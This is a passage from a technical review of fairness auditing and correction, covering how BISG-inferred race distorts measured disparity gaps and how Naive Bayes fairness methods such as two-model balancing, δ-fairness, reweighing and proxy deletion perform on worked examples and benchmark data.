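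Greengard and Gelman computed every BISG input from Florida's voter file, which records race, and then tested BISG on the same voters, so any error had to come from the independence assumption. The statewide totals were off by at most about 2%. But BISG underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of them. Its statewide Hispanic total was still 1.9% too high, so overestimates in a few counties with many Hispanic voters must have outweighed the underestimates elsewhere. The error is therefore hard to see in a national validation but can be large for a lender that operates in a few counties.

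They also propose a correction that adjusts the estimates to match the actual counts of each surname in each place. In a more realistic test with census inputs, it reduced the average error in Florida's county estimates from 10% to 4%.

### How many people get the wrong race

The inputs are also imperfect. The census undercounts minority groups, and its surname list leaves out many rare minority surnames, as *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes. Loan applicants also differ from the general population, so census shares can be the wrong prior.

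Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version that adds first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters, labelling each voter with the most probable race. The label was right for 81% of them. The 73.9% that the paper reports as accuracy for Black voters is the share of people labelled Black who are Black. The method labelled 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as white, and it labelled 91% of white voters correctly.

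The usual summary statistics can hide errors of this size. *Trends in medical debt in the United States by imputed borrower race*, which uses BISG labels from a credit bureau, cites a concordance of 0.93 for Black borrowers. Concordance is another name for the AUC, so surname and address have a proxy strength of 0.93 for this group. Yet in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) found that among recipients of pandemic business loans, BISG made more than two errors about who was Black for every Black borrower it identified correctly.

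BISG's errors also vary with an area's wealth. It tends to mislabel non-Black people as Black in poorer areas, and according to work by Argyle and Barber that *STRATA* (2025) cites, it often labels minority residents of affluent areas as white.

### Correct probabilities, wrong gap

Turning the probabilities into a gap can introduce a second error, even if every probability is correct. Auditors commonly use three methods. Labelling assigns each person to the most probable group, sometimes dropping people whose probability is below a cutoff. Weighting splits each person between the groups, so the Marlow in the example counts as 0.63 of a member of group 0 and 0.37 of a member of group 1. Regression fits a straight line to the decisions against the probability of belonging to group 1 and uses its slope as the gap.

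In the employer's town, the groups are equally large, and 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 live in the north. For an auditor who knows only addresses, the correct probability of belonging to group 1 is therefore 0.9 for northerners and 0.1 for southerners. The table shows the results of the three methods for the managers' ratings, which depend only on the group, and for the policy of hiring all northerners, which depends only on the address.

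| | Gap in ratings | Gap in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Labelling | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Weighting | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Regression | 0.20 | 1.25 |

Regression estimates the ratings gap correctly but gives an impossible figure for hiring. Weighting is accurate for hiring but misses more than a third of the ratings gap. Labelling gets both gaps wrong, overestimating one and underestimating the other.

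Chen and colleagues derive the bias of weighting. Let W be the information behind the race estimate, such as surname and address. In a large sample, the error in the estimated rate for group s is

− E[Cov(1{S=s}, Ŷ | W)] / P(S=s)

where 1{S=s} is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The covariance compares people with the same W, so it measures whether neighbours from different groups receive different decisions. With two groups, subtracting one error from the other gives

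weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(S, Ŷ | W)] / Var(S)

For the ratings, the covariance is 0.20 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.018 in both parts of town, and the variance of S is 0.25. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives 0.072, so the weighted gap is 0.20 − 0.072 = 0.128. Weighting spreads the difference between neighbours over both groups, so it understates the gap whenever members of group 1 do better than their group 0 neighbours.

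Regression has the opposite weakness. If p is the probability of belonging to group 1, the law of total covariance gives

regression gap = true gap + E[Cov(p, Ŷ | S)] / Var(p)

This covariance compares people within the same group. It is positive if members of a group who live among group 1, or have surnames typical of group 1, receive more favourable decisions than other members of their own group. In the hiring example, the covariance is 0.072 and the variance of p is 0.16, so the bias adds 0.072 / 0.16 = 0.45 to the true gap of 0.80.

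Labelling has both problems, so the direction of its error is hard to predict. Chen and colleagues imagine a lender that mostly approves people in a rich neighbourhood but slightly favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. The true gap is 10 points, but labelling gives 46. Weighting would also overstate the gap, at 18 points, because the difference between neighbours has the opposite sign here.

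### Measured size and direction

Three of these studies compare the gaps measured using inferred race with those measured using better data on race. McCartan and colleagues and Xin and colleagues use the race that North Carolina voters reported. Greenwald and colleagues use race estimated from LinkedIn photographs. These estimates matched borrowers' self-reported race much more closely than BISG estimates did (a correlation of 0.87 against 0.52).

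| Outcome | Gap by reported or image-based race | Gap by inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| Registered as a Democrat, Black minus white (McCartan and colleagues) | 54.6 points | 24.1 (weighting), 32.5 (labelling) |
| Small business loan approved, non-Black minus Black (Greenwald and colleagues) | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Monthly car insurance premium, Black minus white (Xin and colleagues) | $2.66 | $3.42 (labelling) |
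| The same, Hispanic minus white | $3.55 | $3.32 (labelling) |
| The same, Asian minus white | $2.04 | $1.77 (labelling) |

Party registration resembles the managers' ratings. Black and white neighbours register differently, so weighting misses more than half of the gap. This happens even though the most probable race was correct for about 80% of these voters.

The premiums are closer to the hiring example, because race can affect them only through age, sex and ZIP code. Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average premium for a standard driver of that age and sex in that ZIP code. They calculate that the Black–white gap would have shrunk to $1.71 if the labelling errors had been unrelated to premiums within each race. The gap grew instead, because both the errors and the premiums depend on ZIP code. After they controlled for age, sex and neighbourhood income, poverty and unemployment,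 the gap was still larger by inferred race ($2.27) than by actual race ($1.74).

Chen and colleagues estimated race from location alone in about 17 million US mortgage applications. They found that labelling overstated the gaps in approval rates between white and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Labelling was less accurate with stricter cutoffs. A cutoff of 0.9 excluded 63% of applicants and left mainly people in segregated areas, where approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants were lower than elsewhere.

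Greenwald and colleagues add that lenders may respond to the measurement by approving more applicants whom BISG scores as probably Black, whether or not they are Black. This can improve a lender's measured record, but the gap between Black and non-Black applicants with the same score would remain, and weighting would not detect it.

### Estimates that use surnames differently

McCartan and colleagues' own method, BIRDiE, compares surnames within an area. Among people with a given surname, the share of Democrats is an average of the rates for each race, weighted by the race probabilities for that surname. Thousands of surnames therefore give thousands of equations for a few unknown rates. The method assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome once race and area are known, which would be false for a lender that discriminated by name. The outcome can still depend on area. BIRDiE estimated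 the registration gap at 48.5 points, which removes 80% of weighting's error.

Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, estimate the disparity with regression, using race probabilities that start from the racial mix at each income level and leave out the address. In partly synthetic data based on Los Angeles mortgages, their method reduced the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 10.6 to 2.2 points. The baseline was weighting with standard census shares, so the improvement combines the effects of a better estimator and a better prior. Fisher and colleagues work for Stratyfy, a vendor in this field.

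In a simulation by Pace that used ordinary BISG probabilities, regression recovered the gap when a fee depended directly on race, but its estimate was materially biased when the fee depended on neighbourhood income.

### Gaps attributed to an address

Claims about proxies are especially hard to test when race is inferred, because the auditor estimates race from the same address that the lender's model may be using. Suppose an auditor finds that a lender approves 58% of northerners and 42% of southerners. The true gap is 0.13 if the decisions depend only on the address, and 0.20 if they depend only on the group, as the managers' ratings do. The auditor's data are identical in both cases, so the auditor cannot tell whether the address accounts for all of the gap or none of it. Kallus and colleagues proved more generally in 2022 that, without further assumptions, proxies usually determine only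 a range for the gap.

With two groups and correct probabilities, weighting and regression can give such a range. The true gap lies between the two estimates if group 1 does at least as well as its neighbours from group 0, and if people in group 1's areas do at least as well as members of their own group elsewhere. The first condition fails for Chen's lender, where both estimates are too high.

An auditor who has the model's inputs can measure the gap more accurately. Weighting is exact if the race estimate uses every variable that determines the decision. BISG uses only surname and place, while a credit model uses income and payment history. Adding these to BISG as Naive Bayes features would probably create new errors, since income is related to place within every race.

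A gap measured with BISG labels is therefore weak evidence of how much a postcode contributes to disparity, and it can be too large precisely when the postcode matters. Most of the gaps in the earlier sections avoid this problem because they come from files that record sex or race. Huang and Hooker's results for Illinois car insurers may be affected, since they rely on an estimated attribute. Tests of single features also need an adjustment when race is inferred. Sharma lowers the proxy threshold in that case because the estimates pull each region's measured group share towards the base rate.

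## Fairness requirements built into Naive Bayes

An organisation that knows each person's group can use this information to correct its model. In *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, Calders and Verwer proposed three corrections for data whose labels came from a biased decision process. All three aim to make the model's decisions independent of the sensitive attribute, which means a decision gap of zero.

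The simplest correction adjusts one number per group. Naive Bayes with the group as an ordinary feature contains the product P(y) × P(s | y). The correction replaces this product with P(s) × P(y | s), as explained in *That's Not Fair*, a student project by Allgood, Ehrlich and colleagues that implemented the method. The two products are equal, so no prediction changes at first, but the model now contains a separate prior for each group, P(Y=1 | s), which the analyst can raise or lower. Raising the prior for group 0 adds the same amount to the log-odds of everyone in that group. This has the same effect as lowering their threshold, which is how Verwer and Calders (2013) describe the method in *Introducing Positive Discrimination in Predictive Models*.

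Another correction adds a hidden variable for the label each person would have received without bias. It uses expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden labels and refitting the model to those estimates. Take the employer whose managers gave poor ratings to a third of the good workers in group 0, and suppose a pass/fail test depends only on the quality of the work. Among people with poor ratings, 42% of group 0 pass the test, compared with 25% of group 1. A model that assumes the test works equally well in both groups can use this difference to estimate that a poorly rated member of group 0 has a 0.60 probability of being a good worker if they pass and 0.14 if they fail. A biased test would make these estimates wrong. *Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels* (2018) later applied a similar hidden target to probabilistic models in general.

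The best known of the three corrections trains a separate Naive Bayes model for each group and then balances the two models. It also performed best in the original experiments, according to *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns* (Choi, Farnadi and colleagues, 2019).

### One model per group

The two-model method estimates every likelihood within a group:

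P(y, x1, …, xn, s) = P(s) × P(y | s) × P(x1 | y, s) × … × P(xn | y, s)

For the employer, this step alone removes the double counting. The five proxies are unrelated to ratings within each group, so each now has a likelihood ratio of 1. The adjusted-prior method keeps the pooled likelihoods, so living in the south would still lower the score of a member of group 1.

Training a separate model for each group does not help with features that overlap for reasons other than group membership. In the Adult data, marital status and relationship describe the same fact for both men and women, so each of the two models would still count it twice.

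The balancing step works on the counts N(y, s), the number of training cases with outcome y in group s. Kamishima and colleagues describe it as a loop that runs while the decision gap on the training data is above zero:

- If the model makes fewer favourable predictions than there are favourable labels, the loop raises N(1, 0) by 0.01 × N(0, 1) and lowers N(0, 0) by the same amount. Group 0 gets a higher prior.
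- Otherwise, the loop raises N(0, 1) by 0.01 × N(1, 0) and lowers N(1, 1) by the same amount. Group 1 gets a lower prior.
- The loop then recalculates the priors, classifies everyone in the training data again and measures the new gap.

Choosing between the two adjustments in this way keeps the overall share of favourable predictions close to the share in the labels. If a change would make a count negative, Kamishima and colleagues cancel it and end the procedure. The adjustments do not alter the likelihoods P(xj | y, s).

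### An example with a graded test

Suppose the employer replaces the pass/fail test with a graded one. The scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for people with good ratings and on −1 for people with poor ones. This holds in both groups and for all proxy values. A score of t then multiplies the odds of a good rating by exp(2t). As before, 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 have good ratings, and the employer hires everyone whose probability of a good rating is above 0.5.

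| Model | Prior, group 1 | Prior, group 0 | Decision gap | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Naive Bayes with five proxies | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 82.1% |
| One model per group, not balanced | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 84.6% |
| One model per group, equal priors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 84.1% |
| One model per group, balanced | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.00 | −0.13 | 81.9% |

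Training by group nearly halves the gap and makes the model more accurate, because the proxies no longer interfere with the test. Balancing then takes about 90 small steps and has to reverse the order of the priors, so that the model treats group 0 as the group with more good workers. With equal priors, both groups face the same cutoff on the test, and more members of group 1 pass because more of them have good ratings.

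Among people with good ratings, the balanced model in the last row hires 90% of group 0 and 77% of group 1, a difference that the decision gap does not measure. If the ratings are accurate, the model favours group 0 over equally good workers in group 1. But if managers marked group 0 down, some of that group's good workers have poor ratings and are missing from this comparison, so the difference of −0.13 is not a reliable measure of unfairness to group 1.

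Balancing can fail badly when a model gives only a few distinct scores. With the earlier pass/fail test, the two models hire exactly those who pass, leaving a gap of 0.10. The loop lowers the prior of group 1 for 88 steps without changing any decision. The prior is then 0.25, too low for a pass to outweigh, and the model rejects all of group 1 while still hiring 45% of group 0. The loop stops because the gap, now −0.45, is no longer above zero. Real data usually have enough feature combinations for the gap to close in smaller steps.

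### Independent in the model, unequal in practice

A Naive Bayes model describes an imaginary population as well as making predictions. In the row with equal priors, half of each group in that population has a good rating, so rating and group are independent. Kamishima and colleagues introduced the distinction between this model-based independence and actual independence, which requires the decisions to be independent of group when the model classifies real people. The model in the example satisfies model-based independence exactly but still hires 57% of group 1 and 43% of group 0.

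The two can differ because the model's imaginary population does not match the real one. Changing the prior in the model does not change the proportions of real applicants with good and poor ratings. Naive Bayes also assumes that features are independent within each group and outcome, but real applicants' features are correlated, so some combinations are more common in reality than in the model.

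The threshold is another cause, and it would matter even if the model described the population perfectly. Kamishima and colleagues demonstrate this with one yes/no feature. Among people with a favourable outcome, 50% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 have the feature. Among the others, 20% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 have it. The share of favourable outcomes is the same in both groups, so outcome and group are independent by construction. The decisions depend heavily on what that share is:

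| Share of favourable outcomes in both groups | Favourable decisions, group 0 | Favourable decisions, group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 0% |
| 50% | 35% | 35% |
| 60% | 38% | 100% |

At 40%, having the feature raises the probability above one half for a member of group 0 but leaves it at 0.47 for a member of group 1. At 60%, members of group 1 have a probability above one half even without the feature. A requirement on average probabilities would not detect either gap.

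### Results on the census data

To test how much the distinction matters, Kamishima and colleagues built pairs of classifiers that differ only in which kind of independence they enforce. For Naive Bayes, the model-based version trains one model per group and gives both models the same prior. The actual-independence version tries different overall rates of favourable decisions. For each rate, it finds the prior for each group that produces that rate in the training data. It then keeps the rate under which the model fits the data best.

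They also tested two corrections to logistic regression. One adds a penalty during training for dependence between the prediction and sex, and comes in both versions. The other trains a separate model for each group and shifts each group's cutoff until the groups' decision rates match.

| Method | Adult: gap | Adult: accuracy | Dutch: gap | Dutch: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, uncorrected | 0.348 | 82.0% | 0.159 | 78.7% |
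| Naive Bayes, model-based independence | 0.160 | 82.0% | 0.346 | 80.8% |
| Calders and Verwer's two models | 0.000 | 82.5% | −0.003 | 75.7% |
| Naive Bayes, actual independence | 0.002 | 83.7% | −0.002 | 76.5% |
| Logistic regression, model-based penalty | 0.056 | 81.4% | 0.161 | 79.0% |
| Logistic regression, penalty on actual decisions | 0.008 | 82.8% | 0.001 | 71.6% |
| Logistic regression, shifted cutoffs | −0.000 | 84.0% | −0.001 | 77.8% |

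Every method that checked actual decisions reduced the gap to 0.008 or less. The model-based versions left much larger gaps, except for the logistic regression on Adult. That result is misleading because the model gives favourable predictions to only 5% of people, which leaves little room for a large gap. If men make up two thirds of the dataset, about 6.9% of men and 1.3% of women receive favourable predictions, a more unequal ratio than in the labels.

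On the Dutch data, the Naive Bayes model that was in theory independent of sex had more than twice the gap of the uncorrected model. The uncorrected model did not receive sex as an input, while the other used different likelihoods for men and women. Kamiran and Calders' decision trees also had a much larger gap on these data when sex was an input. Equal priors apparently did little to offset the effect of including sex in the model.

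Correction made Naive Bayes slightly more accurate on Adult, even though it gives up information. The uncorrected model predicted too many high incomes, and balancing reduced their share from 32.3% to 23.4%, almost the same as in the labels, which by itself removes many errors. The version for actual independence gained more accuracy by lowering the share to 16.2%. When Kamishima and colleagues held its overall rate at 23.5%, its accuracy was 82.5%, the same as the two-model method's. On the Dutch data, where the uncorrected model's overall rate was already about right, correction lowered accuracy by two to three points.

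Logistic regression with shifted cutoffs was more accurate than corrected Naive Bayes on both datasets. It was still more accurate when the overall rates were equal, at 83.3% against 82.5% on Adult and 77.4% against 75.8% on the Dutch data. An organisation that can use group membership in its decisions therefore has little reason to choose Naive Bayes for the correction.

All these accuracies measure how often predictions match the recorded labels, which may be unfair. Kamishima and colleagues also included fair labels in their synthetic data. These labels depended on 18 of the 20 features, but not on the two that determined the group. They trained only on the unfair labels and tested on both kinds.

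| Method | Accuracy on unfair labels | Accuracy on fair labels | Average absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, uncorrected | 96.5% | 89.1% | 0.183 |
| Naive Bayes, model-based independence | 94.5% | 90.9% | 0.126 |
| Calders and Verwer's two models | 90.8% | 93.2% | 0.014 |
| Naive Bayes, actual independence | 91.1% | 92.5% | 0.013 |

Here the two-model method gains four points of accuracy on the fair labels, although it appears to lose almost six. This result depends on how the researchers built the data, because they made the fair labels independent of the group. If the groups really differed in the outcome, enforcing equal rates would usually reduce accuracy on the true labels as well.

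### When a person discloses the group

Naive Bayes can make a prediction when some features are missing, simply by leaving out their terms. Choi and colleagues use this property to define fairness in terms of disclosure. They compare the probability of a favourable decision before and after the model learns a person's sensitive attributes:

Δ = P(d | x, y) − P(d | y)

Here d is the favourable decision, x is the set of sensitive attributes the person discloses, and y is the set of the person's other known features. If the absolute value of Δ exceeds a limit δ, x and y form a discrimination pattern. A model is δ-fair if it has no such pattern for any combination of known and missing features.

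In Choi and colleagues' example, 20% of decisions are favourable. The sensitive value is present in 20% of favourable cases and 50% of unfavourable ones, so its likelihood ratio is 0.4. Of the two other features, the first is present in 70% of favourable cases and 10% of unfavourable ones, and the second in 80% and 30%.

| Known about the person | Probability before disclosure | After disclosure | Δ |
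|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.20 | 0.09 | −0.109 |
| First feature present, second feature unknown | 0.64 | 0.41 | −0.225 |
| Both features present | 0.82 | 0.65 | −0.172 |

With a limit of 0.2, the model passes for the group as a whole and for every complete profile. Among the complete profiles, the one in the last row has the largest change. The model fails for a person whose second feature is missing, and an audit that used only complete records would miss this case.

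Disclosure multiplies the odds by 0.4 in all three rows, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. For a likelihood ratio r below 1, the largest possible drop is (1 − √r) / (1 + √r), which is 0.225 for r = 0.4. This drop occurs at a starting probability of about 0.61, and the person with one missing feature starts close to that. If r is between 0.67 and 1.49, disclosing the value cannot change the probability by more than 0.1.

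### Disclosure as another double count

If the proxies already identify the group, disclosing it should barely change the prediction. Suppose the employer adds group membership to its ordinary Naive Bayes model. Membership of group 1 has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, and the model applies this ratio in full, however much information about the group the proxies already provide.

| Known proxies, all typical of group 1 | Correct probability, before → after disclosure | Naive Bayes, before → after disclosure |
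|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.83 → 0.88 |

With five proxies, the correct Δ is practically zero, so the whole change of 0.05 in Naive Bayes comes from counting the same information a sixth time. Limiting Δ limits only this sixth count, not the first five, which are already in P(d | y).

A model can therefore be δ-fair and still rely heavily on proxies. Choi and colleagues point out that making the sensitive attributes independent of the decision within the model guarantees δ-fairness. For the employer, this means giving group membership a likelihood ratio of 1. Disclosing group membership then never changes a prediction, so the model is δ-fair for any δ. With five proxies and the pass/fail test, however, its decision gap is still 0.63.

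Choi and colleagues' result that a δ-fair model approximately satisfies demographic parity holds within the model's own distribution, where the proxies are unrelated to the group once the outcome is known. They acknowledge that the guarantee applies only if the Naive Bayes assumption is true, and does not extend to an arbitrary population. Kamishima and colleagues' model-based independence has the same limitation.

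### Finding and removing the patterns

The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of features. For the German credit data, with four sensitive attributes and 16 others, there are about 23 billion. Choi and colleagues search them by adding one feature at a time and calculating an upper bound on the Δ that any further additions could produce. If the bound is too low, the search skips all of those additions. To find the worst pattern in the German data, the search examined about one in 13 million possible patterns.

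The worst patterns can be very rare. In a model of reoffending trained on the COMPAS data, the largest Δ was 0.42, for married white women over 30 with a particular combination of probation and pretrial status. Only 0.02% of people fit this description. Choi and colleagues therefore also rank patterns by how much the model's distribution would have to change to remove them, which gives more weight to common ones. The top pattern in this ranking, being married and over 30, has a Δ of 0.19 and applies to 3.3% of people.

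The training method for a δ-fair model finds the probabilities that fit the data best while keeping Δ within the limit for a list of patterns. The list starts empty. After each fit, the method searches the model for patterns that exceed the limit, adds the worst ones to the list and fits again, until the search finds none. On COMPAS, with a limit of 0.1, the ordinary model had 2,695 such patterns, and three constraints removed them all. The Adult and German credit data have more features and therefore more possible patterns, and between a few dozen and a few thousand constraints removed more than a million of them. Each fit is only locally optimal, so a better δ-fair model may exist.

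| Data | Ordinary Naive Bayes | Two-model method | δ-fair model (δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 88.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Adult | 81.1% | 75.9% | 82.7% |
| German credit | 69.0% | 67.9% | 69.6% |

Choi and colleagues cite these accuracies as an advantage over the two-model method, along with what they call a stricter definition of fairness. But the two-model method has to equalise actual decisions, while the δ-fair model only has to satisfy limits calculated from its own probabilities. They compared the methods' accuracy but not their decision gaps on real people, so the δ-fair model may have kept a gap that the two-model method removed. The 75.9% on Adult is also suspiciously low. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would do equally well, because about 76% of people in these data have low incomes, and Kamishima and colleagues measured 82.5% for the same method on their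 version of Adult.

On the Adult data, the δ-fair model lost about 40% as much log-likelihood (a measure of how well a model fits the data) as a model that made the sensitive attributes independent of the decision. On the COMPAS and German data, it lost about a quarter as much or less. This comparison is relevant to someone who wants to keep part of the sensitive attributes' predictive value, but it provides little information about proxies.

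### More than two groups

The two-model method compares one advantaged group with one disadvantaged group. Boulitsakis-Logothetis extends it to any number of groups, including combinations such as race and sex together, by training a Gaussian Naive Bayes model for each group. At each step, this N-naive-Bayes method finds the advantaged group with the highest rate of favourable decisions and the disadvantaged group with the lowest. It then either lowers the advantaged group's prior or raises the disadvantaged group's prior. The user decides which groups count as advantaged, and only those can lose favourable decisions. The size of each change depends on the group's own counts, which helps when groups differ greatly in size.

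A second version is designed for differential fairness, which limits the ratio between any two groups' rates instead of the difference. It does not take the overall number of favourable predictions into account, so that one small group with a low rate does not lead to large cuts for other groups.

| Task (California, 2018) | Method | Accuracy | Largest gap | Average ratio of disadvantaged to advantaged rates |
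|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by race | Gaussian Naive Bayes | 75.0% | 0.422 | 0.63 |
| | Two models | 75.8% | 0.361 | 0.89 |
| | N models, parity | 74.8% | 0.198 | 1.08 |
| | N models, differential fairness | 73.8% | 0.153 | 1.06 |
| Employment, by race and sex | Gaussian Naive Bayes | 72.7% | 0.300 | 1.02 |
| | Two models | 72.0% | 0.295 | 0.94 |
| | N models, parity | 72.4% | 0.248 | 1.30 |
| | N models, differential fairness | 72.5% | 0.127 | 1.06 |

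With only two models, the average ratio for income improves considerably, but the largest gap between individual groups hardly falls, because balancing two broad groups does not necessarily reduce the differences within them. The N-model versions reduce the largest gap for income by half or more and lower accuracy by about one point or less. They also overshoot, with average ratios above 1, which means that disadvantaged groups now receive more favourable decisions on average. For employment, the parity version raised the average ratio from almost exactly 1 to 1.30.

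None of these methods reduced the gap to zero for every group. Boulitsakis-Logothetis also notes that the balancing relies on each group's labels having the same distribution in the training data as in use. If a bank balances its model on past customers and then attracts a different mix of applicants, the gap can return.

### Blending and thresholds

Junior and colleagues combine ordinary Naive Bayes with the group-specific version. Their classifier mixes the two likelihoods with a weight α between 0 and 1:

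α × P(x | y, s) + (1 − α) × P(x | y)

With α = 0 the method is ordinary Naive Bayes, and with α = 1 it uses a separate model for each group. It then chooses a threshold for each group from that group's scores, so that the groups have the same rate of favourable decisions.

On the Adult dataset, the ratio of men's to women's favourable rates fell from 1.717 to 1.000, and accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.4%. Junior and colleagues also tested each component separately.

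| Version on Adult | Accuracy | Ratio of men's to women's rates | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended likelihoods only | 67.0% | 1.686 | −0.033 |
| Group thresholds only | 71.6% | 1.000 | −0.225 |
| Both | 71.4% | 1.000 | −0.217 |

The thresholds account for nearly all of the change in the ratio. Blending alone barely changes it, and adding blending to the thresholds makes no important difference. The gain in accuracy probably comes from a higher overall rate of favourable predictions. Most people in this rebalanced test set have high incomes, and the published precision and recall imply that the rate rose from 29% to 41%.

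The paper defines the equal opportunity difference as the disadvantaged group's rate minus the advantaged group's, but interprets negative values as favouring the disadvantaged group, the reverse of what the formula implies. Smola and Smola's identity implies that if the decision rates are equal and men more often have high incomes, the model must on average favour women among people with the same recorded income. The difference of −0.217 therefore almost certainly means that, among people with high incomes, women were 21.7 percentage points more likely than men to receive the favourable prediction. The balanced employer model had a gap of −0.13 for the same reason.

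On the COMPAS data, the full method reduced the ratio between racial groups from 2.00 to 1.17, while accuracy fell from 89.0% to 82.3%. On the Framingham heart data, where the ratio was already 0.89, the method raised it to 0.997 with almost no change in accuracy.

### Using the group to decide

Separate models, priors or thresholds for each group only work if the organisation knows a person's group when it makes the decision. This applies to the adjusted-prior and two-model methods, N-naive-Bayes, the blended classifier and all the corrected classifiers in Kamishima and colleagues' tests. A car lender that is not allowed to ask about race would have to estimate it, for example with BISG, and errors in the estimates would carry over into the thresholds. The δ-fair model can decide without the sensitive attribute because it is designed to handle missing features.

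The main objection to these methods is that they treat people differently because of their group. In the balanced example, an applicant from group 1 needs a test score above 0.27 and an applicant from group 0 needs one above −0.27, so if two people both score 0, the employer hires only the one from group 0. Verwer and Calders accept that all three of their methods can be seen as positive discrimination, and Boulitsakis-Logothetis calls N-naive-Bayes a form of affirmative action. Kamishima and colleagues themselves write that people consider it socially and legally unfair to refer to sensitive features in credit or employment decisions.

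Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013), in *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, cite anti-discrimination law as the reason for correcting models. They argue that an organisation with discriminatory historical data would break the law if it trained an ordinary classifier without taking the discrimination into account. They cite, among other laws, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers sex as well as race. A correction that sets a separate credit threshold for each sex may itself be prohibited by this Act, because it looks like the kind of discrimination the Act forbids.

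The strength of the objection depends on whether the labels, here managers' ratings, are accurate. If managers marked down good workers in group 0, a lower cutoff for that group can correct the error. If the ratings are accurate, the lower cutoff gives some people a job because of their group.

Changing the training labels instead would mean that group membership is used only during training. In a method they call massaging, Kamiran and colleagues use Naive Bayes to rank people by their probability of a favourable label. They then relabel the highest-ranked unfavourable cases in the disadvantaged group and the same number of the lowest-ranked favourable cases in the other group. In their example, four of five men and two of five women have favourable labels. Swapping the labels of a woman with a probability of 0.66 and a man with a probability of 0.76 gives three of five in each group. An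 ordinary model trained on the new labels could then make decisions without data on anyone's sex.

But if the ranking depends on proxies, so do the new labels. Suppose the employer whose only proxy is address relabels 50 people in each group. In group 0, the highest-ranked people with poor ratings are the 30 northerners. They receive good ratings first, followed by 20 southerners. In group 1, the 30 southerners with good ratings lose them first, followed by 20 northerners. Half of each group now has a good rating, but 300 of the 500 good ratings belong to northerners, up from 290. The likelihood ratio of a northern address rises from 1.38 to 1.5, and a model trained on the new labels still hires 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0.

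## Removing, merging and adjusting proxies

Relabelling leaves the features unchanged. The employer could instead delete some features, merge several into one, or alter their values. These changes can reduce how much group information the features leak, how much Naive Bayes double-counts it, or both.

### Deleting proxies

When Kamiran and Calders deleted sex and the features most correlated with it, both the decision gap and the accuracy typically fell, for Naive Bayes as well as for decision trees. Deletion was their baseline, and almost all of their own methods gave a better trade-off between gap and accuracy on the Adult dataset. One of these methods, preferential sampling, duplicates some borderline cases and drops others until favourable labels are equally common in both groups. It lowered a decision tree's gap from 16.5 to 3.3 points and its accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%.

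With another of their methods, reweighing, a proxy can stay in the data and still lose its influence. Each training case gets this weight:

weight = share expected if group and label were independent / observed share

In the employer's file, half of the employees belong to group 1 and half have good ratings, so independence would put 25% of them in each combination. Group 1 members with good ratings actually make up 30% of employees, so reweighing gives each of them a weight of 0.25/0.30 = 0.833. Group 1 members with poor ratings get 1.25, and in group 0 the two weights are reversed. The weighted number of northerners with good ratings is then 270 × 0.833 + 20 × 1.25 = 250, and the number with poor ratings is also 250. Address therefore gets a likelihood ratio of 1, as does any other proxy that predicts ratings only through the group. Reweighing works here, unlike relabelling, though both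 need the group only for training. Features that predict ratings within each group still influence the predictions, so a gap between the groups can remain.

Deleting proxies can also correct double counting. If the employer with five proxies and the pass/fail test drops two proxies, the remaining three cannot outweigh the test, and the gap at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 0.63 back to 0.10. Dropping only one would raise the gap to 0.69. The employer could also replace all five with their majority vote, a single feature that records which group most of them point to. Its likelihood ratio of 1.49 is also too small to outweigh the test.

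| Features used with the test | Group guessed correctly | Gap at a threshold of 0.5 | Gap at a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five proxies | 99% | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Majority vote of the five | 99% | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Three proxies | 97% | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| One proxy | 90% | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| None | 55% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At a threshold of 0.5, deleting two proxies helps as much as deleting all five. At 0.7, an applicant who passes the test also needs proxies that point to group 1 to clear the threshold. A model with correct probabilities would apply the same rule, so double counting does not cause the resulting gap between groups, and only removing the group information closes it.

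Making the group hard to recover is therefore a different goal from making the gap small. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) connect the two by treating each decision as a guess about the person's group, with hiring as a guess of group 1 and rejection as a guess of group 0. The average of the two groups' error rates is then (1 − gap)/2. If nobody can guess the group from the features with an average error below e, no decision rule based on those features can have a gap above 1 − 2e. With three proxies, e is 0.028 and the limit is 0.94, although the actual gap at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.10. With the test alone, e is 0.45 and the limit is 0.10. Low recoverability limits the gap for every model and threshold, while correcting double counting improves one model's decisions at some thresholds.

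Deleting two proxies also raises the employer's accuracy from 66% to 75%, whereas Kamiran and Calders usually saw accuracy fall when they deleted attributes, even for Naive Bayes. Losing the useful information in those attributes probably reduced accuracy more than removing the double counting raised it.

### Selecting features for accuracy

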